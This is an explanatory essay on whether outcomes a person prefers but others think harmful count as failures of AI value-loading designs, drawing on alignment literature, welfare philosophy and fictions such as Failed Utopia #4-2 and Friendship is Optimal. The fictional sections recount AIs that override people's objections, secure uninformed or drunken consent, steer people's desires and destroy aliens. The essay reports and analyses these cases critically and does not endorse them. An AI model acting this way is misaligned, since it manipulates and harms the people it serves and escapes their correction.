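# Whether preferred but harmful outcomes count as failures of value-loading AI designs

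## What is value loading, and what would it mean for it to fail?

Value loading is the task of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) to pursue the goals or values its makers intend. In the usual examples of failure, people get something nobody asked for. In other cases, people get exactly what they asked for and like it, but an onlooker thinks the outcome is bad for them. Observers disagree about whether such an outcome is a failure or a success of the AI's design.

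Peter, a hypothetical man of forty, lives alone and has no children. He owns a very capable AI whose makers meant it to give each user the life that user wants. He asks it for a simulated partner "who never disagrees with me" and a virtual fantasy world in which he is a celebrated composer. The AI supplies both, and Peter enters this world nearly every morning for the next forty years. He sees his old friends less and less, and then not at all. Nobody outside ever hears his music. Whenever someone asks, he says he is content. His sister Anna thinks he has thrown his life away, but he considers her a snob.

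The AI has not malfunctioned, and its makers did not trick him. If something failed here, it is not obvious what.

### Three jobs under one name

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave value loading its name in *Superintelligence* (2014). The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 20* summarises his question as how to cause an AI to pursue your goals. Bostrom gives the example of a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. The AI acts to maximise a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible world, so the programmer needs a function that gives higher numbers to worlds with more happiness. But no programming language has "happiness" as a basic term. Defining it with other human words doesn't solve the problem, because the definition must eventually be written in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers.

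One reader of the guide asked what "value loading" covers, since it seemed to mix three jobs: working out what we want, writing that down formally, and making it the AI's motive. Another reader answered that only the last is value loading, and that the first two are the "value problem" and the "formalization problem". People easily confuse the three because a mistake in any of them can produce an AI that does the wrong thing. The makers of Peter's AI did the first job when they decided that it should give people the lives they prefer. For the second, they needed a measure of preference that a computer could use. For the third, they had to train the AI to act on that measure, and not on something that only correlated with it in the training examples.

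Choosing a better goal for an AI can make the goal harder to program. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) gives two examples. It would be fairly easy to program a superintelligent AI to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, but that AI would probably not be safe. The second example is humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer, where those wishes agree. An AI with this goal might well turn out favourably, but nobody in 2014 was anywhere near able to code it.

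The second job has changed a good deal since then. The forum post *Alignment is proven tractable* accepts that Bostrom correctly described the state of the art in 2014. Today's language models learn the ordinary use of "happiness" from text, so programmers don't have to build the concept out of memory addresses. But the first job has changed little. A model can understand the word very well even if no one has settled whether Peter's AI should aim at happiness, or whether contentment in a fantasy world counts as happiness.

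Even if the makers let the AI learn people's values from experience, they would still have to define, at least implicitly, a criterion of what is valuable for the AI to learn about, as the companion guide *Superintelligence 21* notes. The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) likewise argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that somebody has to decide whose conduct the AI learns from, and that the people it learns from could be mistaken.

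Gabriel also doubts the "simple thesis", his name for the idea that engineers can solve the technical problem now and load whatever values they like later. He worries about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. This method suits moral theories based on maximising something. It is less clear how to get such a system to respect rights, which rule out certain acts even when they would increase the total. So the choice of method may limit which values engineers can load later.

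### Six things an AI could aim at

To prefer one option to another is to rank it higher. Peter's actual preferences are what he chooses or says he wants now. His idealised preferences are what he would want under better conditions, such as more knowledge or longer reflection. Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets for an AI, and the AI would treat Peter differently depending on which target it had.

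| Target | What the AI does | What that means for Peter |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | It builds the world, with a partner who agrees even when he proposes to stop taking his medicine |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means by the instruction | It builds the world, with an affectionate partner who speaks up about the medicine |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows that he prefers | It sees him return every morning and keeps the world running |
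| Informed preferences | What the person would want if he were rational and informed | It works out what he would choose with full knowledge of both lives, which may be the same world |
| Interests | What is best for the person, objectively speaking | It weighs his health, his friendships and his autonomy, and may offer him much less of the fantasy |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | It lets him be if the governing principles put liberty first, and perhaps not if they stress ties to other people |

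A preference-deferring AI design aims to satisfy people's preferences, actual or idealised. Designs that target revealed or informed preferences plainly qualify. Designs that target instructions or expressed intentions also qualify, since what a person says he wants now is one form of actual preference, though a very literal AI may obey his words and miss what he wants. An AI that aims at Peter's interests is not preference-deferring, because it could go against every wish he has or would have. An AI that aims at values is a borderline case, since it still defers to Peter in a way if "values" means his own moral beliefs, but may not if it means his society's.

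Preference-deferring targets are very common in the research literature. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. Only 9% used principles as the basis. The sample is somewhat skewed towards this result because the team found the papers by following citations to four well-known works, all about training models with human feedback or preferences. The figures therefore describe that tradition better than they describe the wider literature, though much of how developers train language models comes from that tradition.

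Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the approach "preferentist". For a single person it comes to this: an AI is aligned if it acts so as to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. The AI must then find out what the preferences are, and a common method is to assume that people choose well but with some random error. In symbols,

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)]),

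where P(c) is the probability that the person makes choice c, E[U(c)] is the utility he can expect from it, and β measures how reliably he picks the better option. At β = 0 he chooses at random, and as β grows he comes closer to never making a mistake.

Under this model, if Peter chooses each morning between the fantasy world and a day outside it, the odds that he picks the fantasy are exp(β · d), where d is the difference in expected utility between the two. If he picks it on 99 mornings out of 100, then β · d is the natural logarithm of 99, or about 4.6, and the AI infers a strong preference for the fantasy world. The model allows only for random mistakes. If Peter makes the same mistake every morning, out of habit or fear or addiction, the AI counts it as more evidence of what he wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that real people err systematically. They also cite earlier work by Armstrong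 and Mindermann showing that, without further assumptions about how people reason, the same behaviour fits the absurd hypothesis that a person is trying to *frustrate* his own preferences.

Knowing more about Peter's reasons would help with that problem, but it would not answer Anna, who may accept that he truly prefers his world and still think it a waste. Gabriel allows for her view. He observes that people have preferences for things that harm them and that, if Hume was right, someone with perfect information who reasons flawlessly about means could still have any end.

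### Execution failure and target failure

Complaints about execution failures and target failures in an AI can sound alike. An execution failure occurs when the AI does not deliver what its target specifies. A target failure occurs when it does, but the target was the wrong one. Suppose the AI had misread Peter and put him in a world of competitive chess, which bores him. That would be an execution failure, and Peter himself would complain. In the story as told, the makers chose people's actual preferences as the target and the AI satisfied Peter's, so there was no execution failure. If Anna is right, there was a target failure, and if Peter is right, there was no failure at all.

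The classification depends on the target as much as on the outcome. If the makers had told the AI to serve Peter's interests, the same forty years would count as an execution failure on Anna's view of those interests. Bad execution can also turn out well. If the fantasy world had so many faults that Peter gave up on it and called his friends, Anna might be very pleased.

The best-known cautionary tales describe less puzzling target failures. *The Value Loading Problem* (Yudkowsky 2015) describes an AI that learns from examples of happy, smiling people and eventually fills the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Whether the fault lies in the target or the execution depends on what its makers managed to specify, but nobody wanted the result. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012) considers an AI whose goal is to satisfy as much human desire as possible,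 and which might find it easier to rewire people to desire nothing except to lie quietly on the ground. That AI would fully meet its target, and its makers would be horrified. In both stories the makers could recognise the error by their own values. As Yudkowsky puts it, we get what we programmed, "but not necessarily what we wanted". Peter's case is different because his makers got the outcome they wanted for him, and he wanted it too.

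Disputes like this already arise over ordinary software. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, give the example of recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a user sees next. A system that maximises clicks may do just what its designers want, but critics may still call it misaligned with social values such as cohesion or truthfulness. The designers and critics can both be right about the facts, because the designers are comparing the system with their own intentions and the critics with an outside standard.

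"Value loading" has the same two meanings. In Bostrom's question, the AI is supposed to pursue "your goals", and by that definition the makers of Peter's AI succeeded. Yudkowsky explains Bostrom's term as building superintelligences that want outcomes that are, for lack of a better word, "good". By that definition, whether they succeeded depends on whether Peter's life is a good one.

### Failure by what standard?

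Anyone who calls Peter's life a failure of the design needs to say what the design fell short of. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) separates two senses of "misaligned": departing from a specified target, and producing a harmful outcome. Großmann argues that harm cannot by itself establish misalignment, and that a fair judgement needs a target fixed in advance. Otherwise, people can say after almost any bad result that they did not "really" intend it. A similar rule applies in negligence law, where a court asks what a person could have known at the time. This rule is sound for assigning blame to a system, but the makers cannot use it to choose the target.

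The makers' intention is the easiest standard to apply, and Peter's AI meets it. It is also undemanding, since an AI can meet it even if its makers' intentions are foolish or selfish. Definitions of alignment often leave unclear whose intention they mean. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning about machines with objectives "imperfectly aligned with our own", where "our" could refer to the makers, the users or everybody.

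Anna could appeal instead to Peter's own later judgement. If at eighty he wishes he had lived otherwise, his regret has an authority that her disapproval lacks. But he might be delighted at forty-five, bitter at sixty and reconciled at eighty, so Anna would have to specify the age at which his judgement counts. By eighty he will also have spent decades in a world that the AI runs, so even if he reports no regrets, the AI may have shaped that judgement. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) observes that testing whether preferences are satisfied cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that wins their agreement by shaping what they come to want.

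A third candidate is Peter's welfare, meaning how well his life goes for him. *Positive Alignment* (2026) holds that preferences and well-being often diverge, so an AI that optimises for preferences can work against a user's ultimate goals. How far they can diverge depends on the theory of welfare. If a good life is just one in which a person gets what he wants, Anna has much less to complain about.

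Peter's choice also affects other people, including his sister Anna and his friends, who have lost him. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) counts harm to society, as well as harm to the user, as a sign of misalignment. A design could pass every test that concerns Peter and still fail by harming society, particularly if millions of people made his choice.

The last candidate is moral truth. By this standard, the design failed if it brought about something that was in fact morally worse than an alternative it could have brought about. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes, and anti-realists deny this. Gabriel thinks this dispute has limited importance for AI, because in practice an AI can only follow somebody's beliefs about value, whether or not moral facts exist. Even if they do, Anna would have to say whose beliefs Peter's AI should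 have followed, and why those beliefs should take priority over Peter's.

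## Which preferred outcomes are in dispute?

Peter is fictional, but writers on AI have argued over cases like his since at least 2009. That year Yudkowsky published a short story in which an AI forces ideal partners on everyone, and an essay in which people choose such partners for themselves. In 2012 a writer using the name Iceman published a story about an AI that moves humanity, with people's consent, into a virtual world of ponies. These futures horrified some readers, while others wanted to live in them.

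### Happiness by force

In Yudkowsky's story "Failed Utopia #4-2", a happily married man called Stephen Grass wakes up in a stone cell. A fingertip he lost years ago has grown back, and an astonishingly beautiful woman is weeping in the corner. A withered figure appears and explains that somebody raised an AI from infancy and gave it a single wish, that people should be happy, because he thought this wish contained all the others. He added 107 precautions, including that the AI could never want to lie or tamper with a human mind. The AI matured in about three hours, sooner than he expected.

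The AI concluded that men and women can make each other somewhat happy, but not as happy as possible, because neither sex is close enough to what the other wants in a partner. A precaution prevented it from closing the gap by altering people's minds. So it sent all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere else very far away, and it created new people to be their partners. The woman in the cell is one of them. She is conscious, has feelings, and is five minutes old. The AI has also stopped Stephen from ageing, made lethal violence impossible, and adjusted his body so he will thrive on cake. It expects humanity to be considerably happier starting in about a week.

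Stephen, who will not see his wife or daughter for a long time, asks the AI to die. By then 89.8% of humanity has made the same request, and at 90% one of the precautions shuts the AI down. The AI vanishes moments later, but everything it has done stays in place.

Nobody in this story wanted the outcome, so it is a poor example of the danger of giving humans what they want, although people sometimes discuss it that way. The AI tells Stephen that it knows exactly how people would have wished it to be programmed if they had foreseen the consequences, but that it was not programmed to care. Its target was happiness, which it predicts it will deliver, so this is a target failure. An AI that deferred to actual preferences would have left Stephen's marriage alone, since he objected as soon as he heard the plan. By the AI's own account, so would one that deferred to idealised preferences. The story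 therefore tests a design that maximises happiness, not one that defers to preferences.

The programmer deliberately left human objections off his list of prohibitions because he knew that people can be mistaken about what will make them happy. Anna believes the same about Peter. But if an AI is allowed to overrule a person's objections, rather than defer to them, whenever it predicts that he will be happier, then it is also allowed to break up a good marriage to provide a better one.

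Many readers liked Stephen's new world. One called it an epic improvement on the present and on almost every utopia they had read about. Another struggled to think of a reason not to prefer it to the present. A third thought it failed as a utopia but would probably accept it if the only alternative were to change nothing. One married reader doubted that a forced but amicable divorce would make nine in ten people wish the AI dead, and suspected the AI had done something worse that the story leaves out, such as abandoning the children on Earth.

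Yudkowsky was taken aback and wondered "how bad I would actually have to make a Utopia" before people stopped defending it. He also wondered whether women would be as quick to defend the same story told from the wife's side. He suspected that some of his readers were just being contrary, but he also considered that he might rank this world low only because he was comparing it with better ones he had in mind.

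That second explanation fits the comments rather well. The defenders were mostly comparing Mars with the present, in which everyone ages and dies. Yudkowsky was comparing it with what such a powerful AI could have done instead. A world without murder or old age might well be better than ours and still be a terrible use of the AI that made it. When someone calls an outcome good, it helps to know what they are comparing it with.

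### Ideal partners by choice

*Interpersonal Entanglement* (Yudkowsky, 2009) considers a case in which nobody is forced. It starts with a remark by a chat-room user called reedspacer that living in your own volcano lair with catgirls would probably vastly improve most people's standard of living. By "catgirl" Yudkowsky means any romantic or sexual partner who is not sentient, meaning one who has no experiences. The partner can be male or female and needn't look like a cat. He calls the remark Reedspacer's Lower Bound, and by this standard, if a grand vision of the future is less fun than the volcano lair, we should choose the lair instead. He thinks this rules out a surprising number of proposals, including the Christian heaven.

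Yudkowsky thinks we should aim higher than this lower bound, because he objects to mindless partners. He sees sex and romance as a main part of "multiplayer fun". A lover cares what is going on in the other person's mind and sympathizes, smiling when the other smiles and wincing when the other winces. Yudkowsky doubts that anything else in human life is as complicated. If people get the same pleasure from a mindless partner, he thinks, romance becomes a single-player game and people lose the most complex enjoyable thing they do. He worries that human existence could "collapse into sterile simplicity" if we removed even one major value, so he is very protective of this one.

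One commenter replied that parenting and politics are both more complicated than romance, and that it makes little sense to do either with simulated people. If so, the most complex parts of human life would remain as complex as before. It is also unclear why complexity should make a life better for the person living it. A six-year court battle over a divorce is far more complicated than a contented marriage. Yudkowsky does specify complex *fun*, which excludes the divorce, but someone who has more fun with a simpler partner could reasonably doubt that he is missing anything.

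Another commenter disputed the assumption that a simulated partner must be simple, and thought Yudkowsky was picturing catgirls who were too easy. The commenter argued that a chess computer really does try to beat you, although it feels nothing, and that the best player in the world might find it a more interesting opponent than any human. Similarly, someone designing a partner to help a person flourish, and not merely to please him, could search among all possible minds. Human minds are a tiny part of that range, and the best partner might be far outside it. Insisting on human partners might then mean giving up an enormous amount of real quality of life. The commenter allowed that having a human partner might be worth even that sacrifice, but asked Yudkowsky not to understate how large it could be.

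Yudkowsky answered that knowing the people around you aren't real has to change your feelings or your values. If you sympathise with a partner who has no feelings, he argued, you are either deceiving yourself about a person who doesn't exist or changing what you value. If you don't, you lose the bond between two minds and any deeper bond that future technology might allow.

A demanding partner would make romance difficult again, and perhaps complex again, so the objection about simplicity loses most of its force. The remaining objection is that no real person is there. The chess comparison is a weak answer to it, because a chess player mainly wants a hard game, whereas most lovers want someone to love them back. But someone who wanted wit, company and good sex, and had stopped caring whether a real person provided them, would lose nothing he still valued, so the comparison would work for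 him.

The essay also describes a wish of this kind that did not last. A friend told Yudkowsky that he wanted to spend a million years having sex with catgirls. When Yudkowsky said he would get bored, the friend said he would modify his brain to prevent that. A couple of years later the friend had changed his mind, without ever having lived out the fantasy. This is only one case, and Yudkowsky attributes the original wish to the pull of a vivid fantasy. But an AI that had granted both wishes immediately would have removed the boredom that might have led him to stop.

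Other commenters described milder versions of the case. One pointed out that people could leave the volcano lair whenever they liked and meet someone else who had got bored and left theirs. Another, who was in a happy relationship and watched a little pornography, saw nothing sad in an occasional catgirl on the side, but thought it would be sad for a person to have no human relationships at all. Several thought that most people would ask for sentient companions anyway. That would avoid Yudkowsky's worry, but it would create new people to serve a purpose, and they would have moral claims of their own.

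Yudkowsky accepts that there is a problem to solve. Few people are what their partners would most prefer, and he notes that men and women differ on average in how often they want sex. He would rather give both sexes a few small psychological nudges than see them drift apart with their simulated lovers. A commenter objected that these nudges are brain modification too, and that Yudkowsky seemed to mind such changes only when he disliked their purpose.

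He ends by wishing that humankind would stay together, at least for as far ahead as he can see, but admits that he cannot quite argue that this wish should be "binding on someone who doesn't have it". He has explained why he would regret a future in which humankind separates, but he hasn't shown that the people living in it would be making a mistake.

### Friendship and ponies

In "Friendship is Optimal", people consent, in a sense, to nearly everything that happens to them. According to TV Tropes' summary, the plot begins when the toy company Hasbro orders an online game based on its cartoon *My Little Pony*. Hanna, who runs the games studio and is one of the world's leading AI experts, builds an AI called CelestAI to play the ruler of the pony kingdom. She gives it one drive, to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". She builds it partly because she wants to finish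 before somebody else builds a worse one. Her fear is reasonable in the story, where a depressed programmer accidentally creates an AI that plans to release a plague that fixes every human face in a smile.

CelestAI then invents a way to upload people, moving their minds into the computer that runs the game. Uploading destroys the body. Each person becomes a pony and lives in a "shard", a region of the virtual world whose landscape and inhabitants CelestAI designs to suit that person. Nobody ages or falls seriously ill, and death is not permanent, since a person who dies just goes to the hospital.

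David is lonely and has had no luck with dating. He falls for Butterscotch, a pony in the game, after defending her from bullies. When he uploads, CelestAI gives her a neural network of her own, and she becomes, in the summary's word, "real". She keeps most of her history, but CelestAI removes the years of bullying. Lars works at the studio and cares mainly about money and status. He hates his first month as a pony, until he asks CelestAI to change his brain so that he enjoys it. He then demands to know why CelestAI didn't arrange for him to want the change, and realises that it did.

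CelestAI may not upload anyone without consent, but the consent need not be informed. According to TV Tropes, saying the right words is enough, even if the speaker doesn't understand them or isn't of sound mind. CelestAI gets Lars drunk to make him easier to persuade. It may not coerce people, but it may arrange their circumstances so that they agree, and it is very good at this. This raises a separate problem of how much a choice counts when the AI has steered someone towards it.

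By the end, almost everyone has uploaded. The last man on Earth refuses and dies of old age or something like it, and CelestAI turns the planet into computer hardware. It then does the same to other star systems and galaxies. It uploads one alien species that fits its definition of "human" and destroys others that don't.

Gwern's essay *MLP*, mostly about the cartoon and its fans, reports that readers split fairly evenly between seeing the story as a utopia and as a horrifying dystopia. A typical reader, according to Gwern, thought that this world "would be hell, but it's better than our world today". This is one well-read fan's impression, and nobody seems to have counted the readers on each side. But a second page on TV Tropes similarly reports that some readers needed to be told that the story was meant as cosmic horror, not wish-fulfilment.

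The defenders' reasons resemble those of the people who liked Stephen's Mars. A commenter on *A tentative dialogue with a friendly boxed super AGI* saw the story as a utopia because it preserved a lot of what is valuable in the world and because lots of people seemed satisfied. The commenter would choose that world over the present one, but denies that it is the best possible. *Varieties of Doom* (2025) calls the novella "quasi-utopian". A reviewer in the *Friendship is Optimal* thread on a science-fiction forum considers the humans absurdly lucky compared with everyone else who tinkers with building a superintelligence, because most of them survive as recognisable descendants of themselves and have their values satisfied.

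Several different things could horrify a reader. Killing the aliens is obviously wrong, but CelestAI does it because Hanna forgot to protect anyone outside a narrow definition of "human", which is a separate problem from whether uploaded people live well. Accepting drunken consent is wrong for familiar reasons. The requirement that everyone be a pony is odd, because it is the one condition nobody can negotiate in a design that otherwise defers to people's preferences. A man who cares about mountaineering can climb all the mountains he likes, but only as a pony, and if he dislikes having hooves, CelestAI will offer to change how he feels about them.

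If Hanna had got all of this right, so that the aliens were safe, people knew what they were agreeing to, and the ponies were optional, many readers would have much less to object to. The reviewer on the science-fiction forum says that the benevolent AI in another fictional universe would gladly satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies if that suited them, though with "rather tighter consent rules". This reviewer apparently doesn't find a customized virtual life horrifying in itself, but other readers do, and they would still object to the corrected version.

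### What separates the cases

The cases differ in whether people wanted the outcome, what they knew, what the AI did to them and whether they could go back.

| | Ideal partners on Mars | Ideal partners by choice | The pony world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people ask for it? | No | Yes | Some did; others came round after much persuasion |
| Did they consent? | No, and nearly 90% asked for the AI's death | Yes | Yes, under a rule that accepts almost any "yes" |
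| Were they informed? | Only after it had happened | Probably; Yudkowsky's reply to his critic assumes that they know | Often not, and the rule doesn't require it |
| Did the AI alter their minds? | No, only their bodies | Not necessarily, though one man proposed to remove his own boredom | Yes, a little on arrival and more on request |
| Are the partners sentient? | Yes | No | Yes, at least after David uploads |
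| Can people go back? | Not for decades, until they have rebuilt the technology to travel | Apparently, if they can leave the lair | No, because the body is gone |

The entry on sentience in the pony world rests partly on interpretation. *Varieties of Doom* holds that the ponies CelestAI creates are full people, with about the same moral worth as their human companions, and that they exist only to be the perfect cast for someone else's life. Before he uploads, David is in love with a Butterscotch who may be only a game character. His feelings for her are apparently the same after he uploads, although the facts about her are very different.

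Someone who condemns the outcome on Mars or in the pony world can usually object that people didn't consent, lacked a relevant fact or couldn't leave. Ideal partners by choice are harder to condemn, because most of those faults are absent. But Yudkowsky's essay is about the whole species. It mixes the question of whether a simulated lover is bad for the person who has one with the sadness of men and women separating, which is a loss to society and needs its own treatment. A case involving only one person would help separate the two.

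### Ana

Ana, a thirty-six-year-old translator of technical manuals, asks an AI for a partner and a world to live in with him, a harbour town with a long autumn and a language she has to learn. The AI didn't suggest the idea or promote it. Before she starts, it tells her plainly that the partner will have no feelings and that nobody else will live in the town. She understands this and never forgets it. Unlike Ana, the users in Robert Nozick's thought experiment of the experience machine, a device that gives people any experience they want, believe while they are connected that it is all really happening.

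The AI does not alter her mind. Her partner argues with her about money and is often right, so no one can complain that she has chosen an easy life. She has no children or other dependants, she has kept her flat and her savings, and she can leave whenever she likes. In the second year she leaves for three weeks to stay with a cousin, enjoys the visit, and goes back. Ten years later she is still there and content.

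Few real cases will be this simple, and Peter's isn't. No one has lied to Ana, pressured her, altered her or locked her in, and no sentient being was made to keep her company. Anyone who still thinks the AI's design has failed must say that the life itself is bad for her, even though she knows what it is and prefers it to the one she left.

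## How can something a person prefers be bad for that person?

Someone who accepts every fact in Ana's story and still thinks her life is bad for her needs a theory of welfare, or well-being. Philosophers distinguish welfare from other ways of judging a life. Ana's life may go very well for her even if she is neglecting her cousin or wasting a gift for languages that could benefit other people.

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) sorted theories of well-being into three kinds in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*. His classification has become standard. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

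### Happiness

The hedonist Jeremy Bentham held that a life goes better the more pleasure and the less pain it contains, and he measured each pleasure by its duration and intensity. By that measure, Ana is doing well. She has been content for ten years, and it makes no difference that her partner feels nothing, because only her own feelings count. A hedonist could still think she chose badly if she would have been happier outside, but nothing in her story suggests that she would have been.

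Parfit thought Bentham's kind of hedonism rested on a mistake about pleasure. Quenching a thirst, hearing music and solving a problem have no feeling in common, so he concluded that they are pleasures because we want these experiences while we are having them. He gives the example of Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. On Parfit's "Preference-Hedonism", the torment was better for Freud because he preferred it, whereas on Bentham's simpler view he preferred something that was worse for him. A simple hedonist can therefore accept that preferred outcomes may be harmful, since people quite often prefer things that make them less happy.

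The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* tests Bentham's way of measuring pleasure with a thought experiment. A soul waiting in heaven can choose eighty years as a fulfilled human being, or as many years as it likes as an oyster with very faint pleasures. If only duration and intensity count, a long enough oyster life must be better than the human one. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid such results by ranking some pleasures above others in quality, and he left the ranking to people who have experienced both kinds. This makes it hard for a follower of Mill to rank Ana's pleasures low, because she lived for thirty-six years outside the harbour town and ten in it, and so can judge the two lives better than nearly anyone who disapproves of her.

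### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, attacks the assumption that nothing matters about a life except how it feels from the inside. If that were so, a machine that gave you better feelings would give you a better life. In his example, you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and you think and feel that you are writing a great novel or making a friend.

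Nozick then rules out irrelevant reasons for refusing to plug in. If you can't think of good experiences, you can pick from a library drawn from other people's lives. Nobody needs you to stay outside, because everyone else can plug in too. You come out every two years to choose your experiences for the next two. He expects you to refuse anyway. If you do, and your refusal isn't a mistake, something matters to you besides how your life feels.

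Nozick suggests that we want to do things, and not just have the experience of doing them. He suggests that we also want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone who has floated in a tank for years is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind nor witty. The third thing he thinks we want is contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. He then imagines machines that would satisfy some of these desires. A transformation machine would turn you into whatever sort of person you'd like to be, and a result machine would produce in the world any result you would have produced. He is most disturbed that all these machines live our lives for us.

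If the argument works, hedonism is false, and so is every other theory on which only conscious states count. It would not show which theory is true, because desire theorists and objective list theorists can both explain the refusal to plug in. It also would not prove that life on the machine is a bad life. When Nozick returned to the subject in 1989, he asked only whether plugging in would be the very best life, set aside people whose alternative was torture, and had no objection to short visits.

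The refusal may not support the conclusion, because people might refuse out of fear or attachment to the life they already have. It therefore matters how they answer when researchers vary the story. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hedonists have a better reply: they can admit that the intuition is strong and explain where it comes from. People who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it, so we are happier if we believe that novels and friends matter for their own sake. We would believe this whether or not hedonism were true, so the reply weakens Nozick's evidence but gives no reason to be a hedonist.

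Much of Nozick's argument doesn't apply to Ana. She really has learned a language, and she makes choices every day, which Nozick doubted anyone on the machine could do. Anybody who spent a week with her could say whether she is patient or sharp-tongued. His complaint about reality still applies, because her town is artificial and nobody shares it. Nozick found it distressing that people on the machine would be alone in their illusions, and he wondered whether it was worse that others don't share your world or that you are cut off from theirs. Ana has no illusions, but she too is cut off from other people's world for as long as she stays.

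### Wanting the thing itself

*Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) describes the simplest form of the desire theory, on which it is good for us to get what we want and bad for us not to. A desire is fulfilled when the thing we want happens, whether or not we feel fulfilled. The experience machine is therefore not a counterexample to this theory, because the man in the tank wanted to write a great novel and has only had the experience of writing one.

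Suppose another customer, Tomas, wants a wife who loves him. The AI gives him a simulated wife and lets him believe she is a real woman from the next town. He is exactly as happy as Ana, so a hedonist would rate their lives equally. On the desire theory, he is much worse off than he thinks, because he wants somebody to love him and nobody does. Nozick makes the same point about a man whose friends praise his art and laugh at it behind his back. The man enjoys their admiration because he thinks it is real, and he wants real admiration.

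Some desire theorists would disagree about Tomas. If every desire counts, the theory has odd results. In Parfit's example, he meets a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, strongly hopes that the stranger will recover, and never hears of him again. If the stranger does recover, it is hard to believe that Parfit's own life has gone better. Parfit therefore counts only desires about one's own life, and on that view Tomas is still badly off. Heathwood considers counting only what affects a person's awareness. That would exclude the stranger's recovery, but it would also mean that a spouse's affair does you no harm if you never find out, and that the AI's lie does Tomas no harm.

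If the design was meant to satisfy Tomas's preferences, and those preferences were about the world, this is an execution failure, because the AI gave him something that only felt like what he wanted. A version that measured its success by his smiles or his answers to a questionnaire would never detect the error.

Ana wanted the company of a partner she knew would have no feelings, and she got it. If she also wants somebody to love her, as most people do, that desire is unfulfilled. Knowing the truth about her partner means she doesn't share Tomas's false belief, but it doesn't fulfil the desire. On a desire theory, whether her life is bad for her then depends on how strong that desire is and how many of her other desires she would have to give up to pursue it.

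### Can the desire theory allow for harm?

On the simple desire theory, getting what you want is what makes your life go well, so nothing you want for its own sake can be bad for you in itself. It can be bad for you only by keeping you from getting other things you want. Heathwood imagines craving a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has become allergic to cherries. He holds that eating the pie is good for him in itself but bad for him all things considered, because it frustrates his later desires not to feel sick and to go on a hike. Ana's life could be bad for her in this way if, for example, she badly wanted grown-up children at fifty.

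A person can also be glad of a choice when a different one would have been better for them. In Parfit's example, he stays at home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party and never regrets it, but he would never have regretted going to the party either. If a lack of regret proved that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the other. He concludes that we have to compare how strongly he would have preferred each evening while living it. Ana's contentment is therefore evidence, but not proof, that she chose well. She could be glad of her choice every day for ten years and still be worse off than she would have been outside, if life there would have fulfilled stronger desires.

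In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, Heathwood illustrates an awkward consequence of this comparison. He imagines a billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a drug that will gradually make you want them all. If you accept, you can never go back, but the new life will fulfil far more of your desires than the old one would. Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for you, yet he would turn it down and doesn't think that would be irrational.

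It also matters how the theory combines a person's desires. One version adds them all up. Parfit objects that somebody could then improve your life by addicting you to a drug that gives no pleasure, as long as you always had a free supply. For example, if each morning's craving has a strength of 9 and your standing wish not to be an addict has a strength of 3, fulfilling the craving and frustrating the wish leaves you 6 points better off each day, or 2,190 points after a year. Parfit finds this absurd and prefers to count only "global" preferences, which are about a whole life or a whole part of it. In this case, your global preference is not to be an addict.

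Heathwood doubts that the case makes sense. If you still want the injection while having it, then on Parfit's own account of pleasure it must be pleasant, and a harmless, pleasant thing that you want every morning is not very different from coffee. This seems right about the drug, but people also have standing wishes about what sort of life to lead, and these can conflict with what they choose each day. A different Ana might wake up every morning longing for the harbour town and also wish she were not someone who lived there. The sum of her desires could favour the town, but her global preference would be to leave. An AI that learned her preferences from her daily choices, as Peter's does, would learn only about the longing. The Ana of the story has no such conflict, since she prefers this life as a whole to the one she left.

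### Better-informed desires

The standard response to cases like the cherry pie is to count idealised preferences, which are those a person would have if they vividly appreciated all the relevant facts. On this view, an outcome someone prefers can be bad for them if their preference rests on a mistake. Heathwood would probably not have wanted the pie if he had known about his allergy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan who began training as a monk at the earliest possible age. He can remain a monk or leave the monastery to become a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no idea what the other lives would be like. He might well have been better off as a cook. Ana is better informed than the monk, because she already knew the outside world well when she left it and was told the truth about the town. But she cannot vividly appreciate what ten years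 with a man she never met would have been like. If she would have wanted those years more had she been able to appreciate them, then on this theory she lost something by her choice, although nobody can point to a fact she got wrong.

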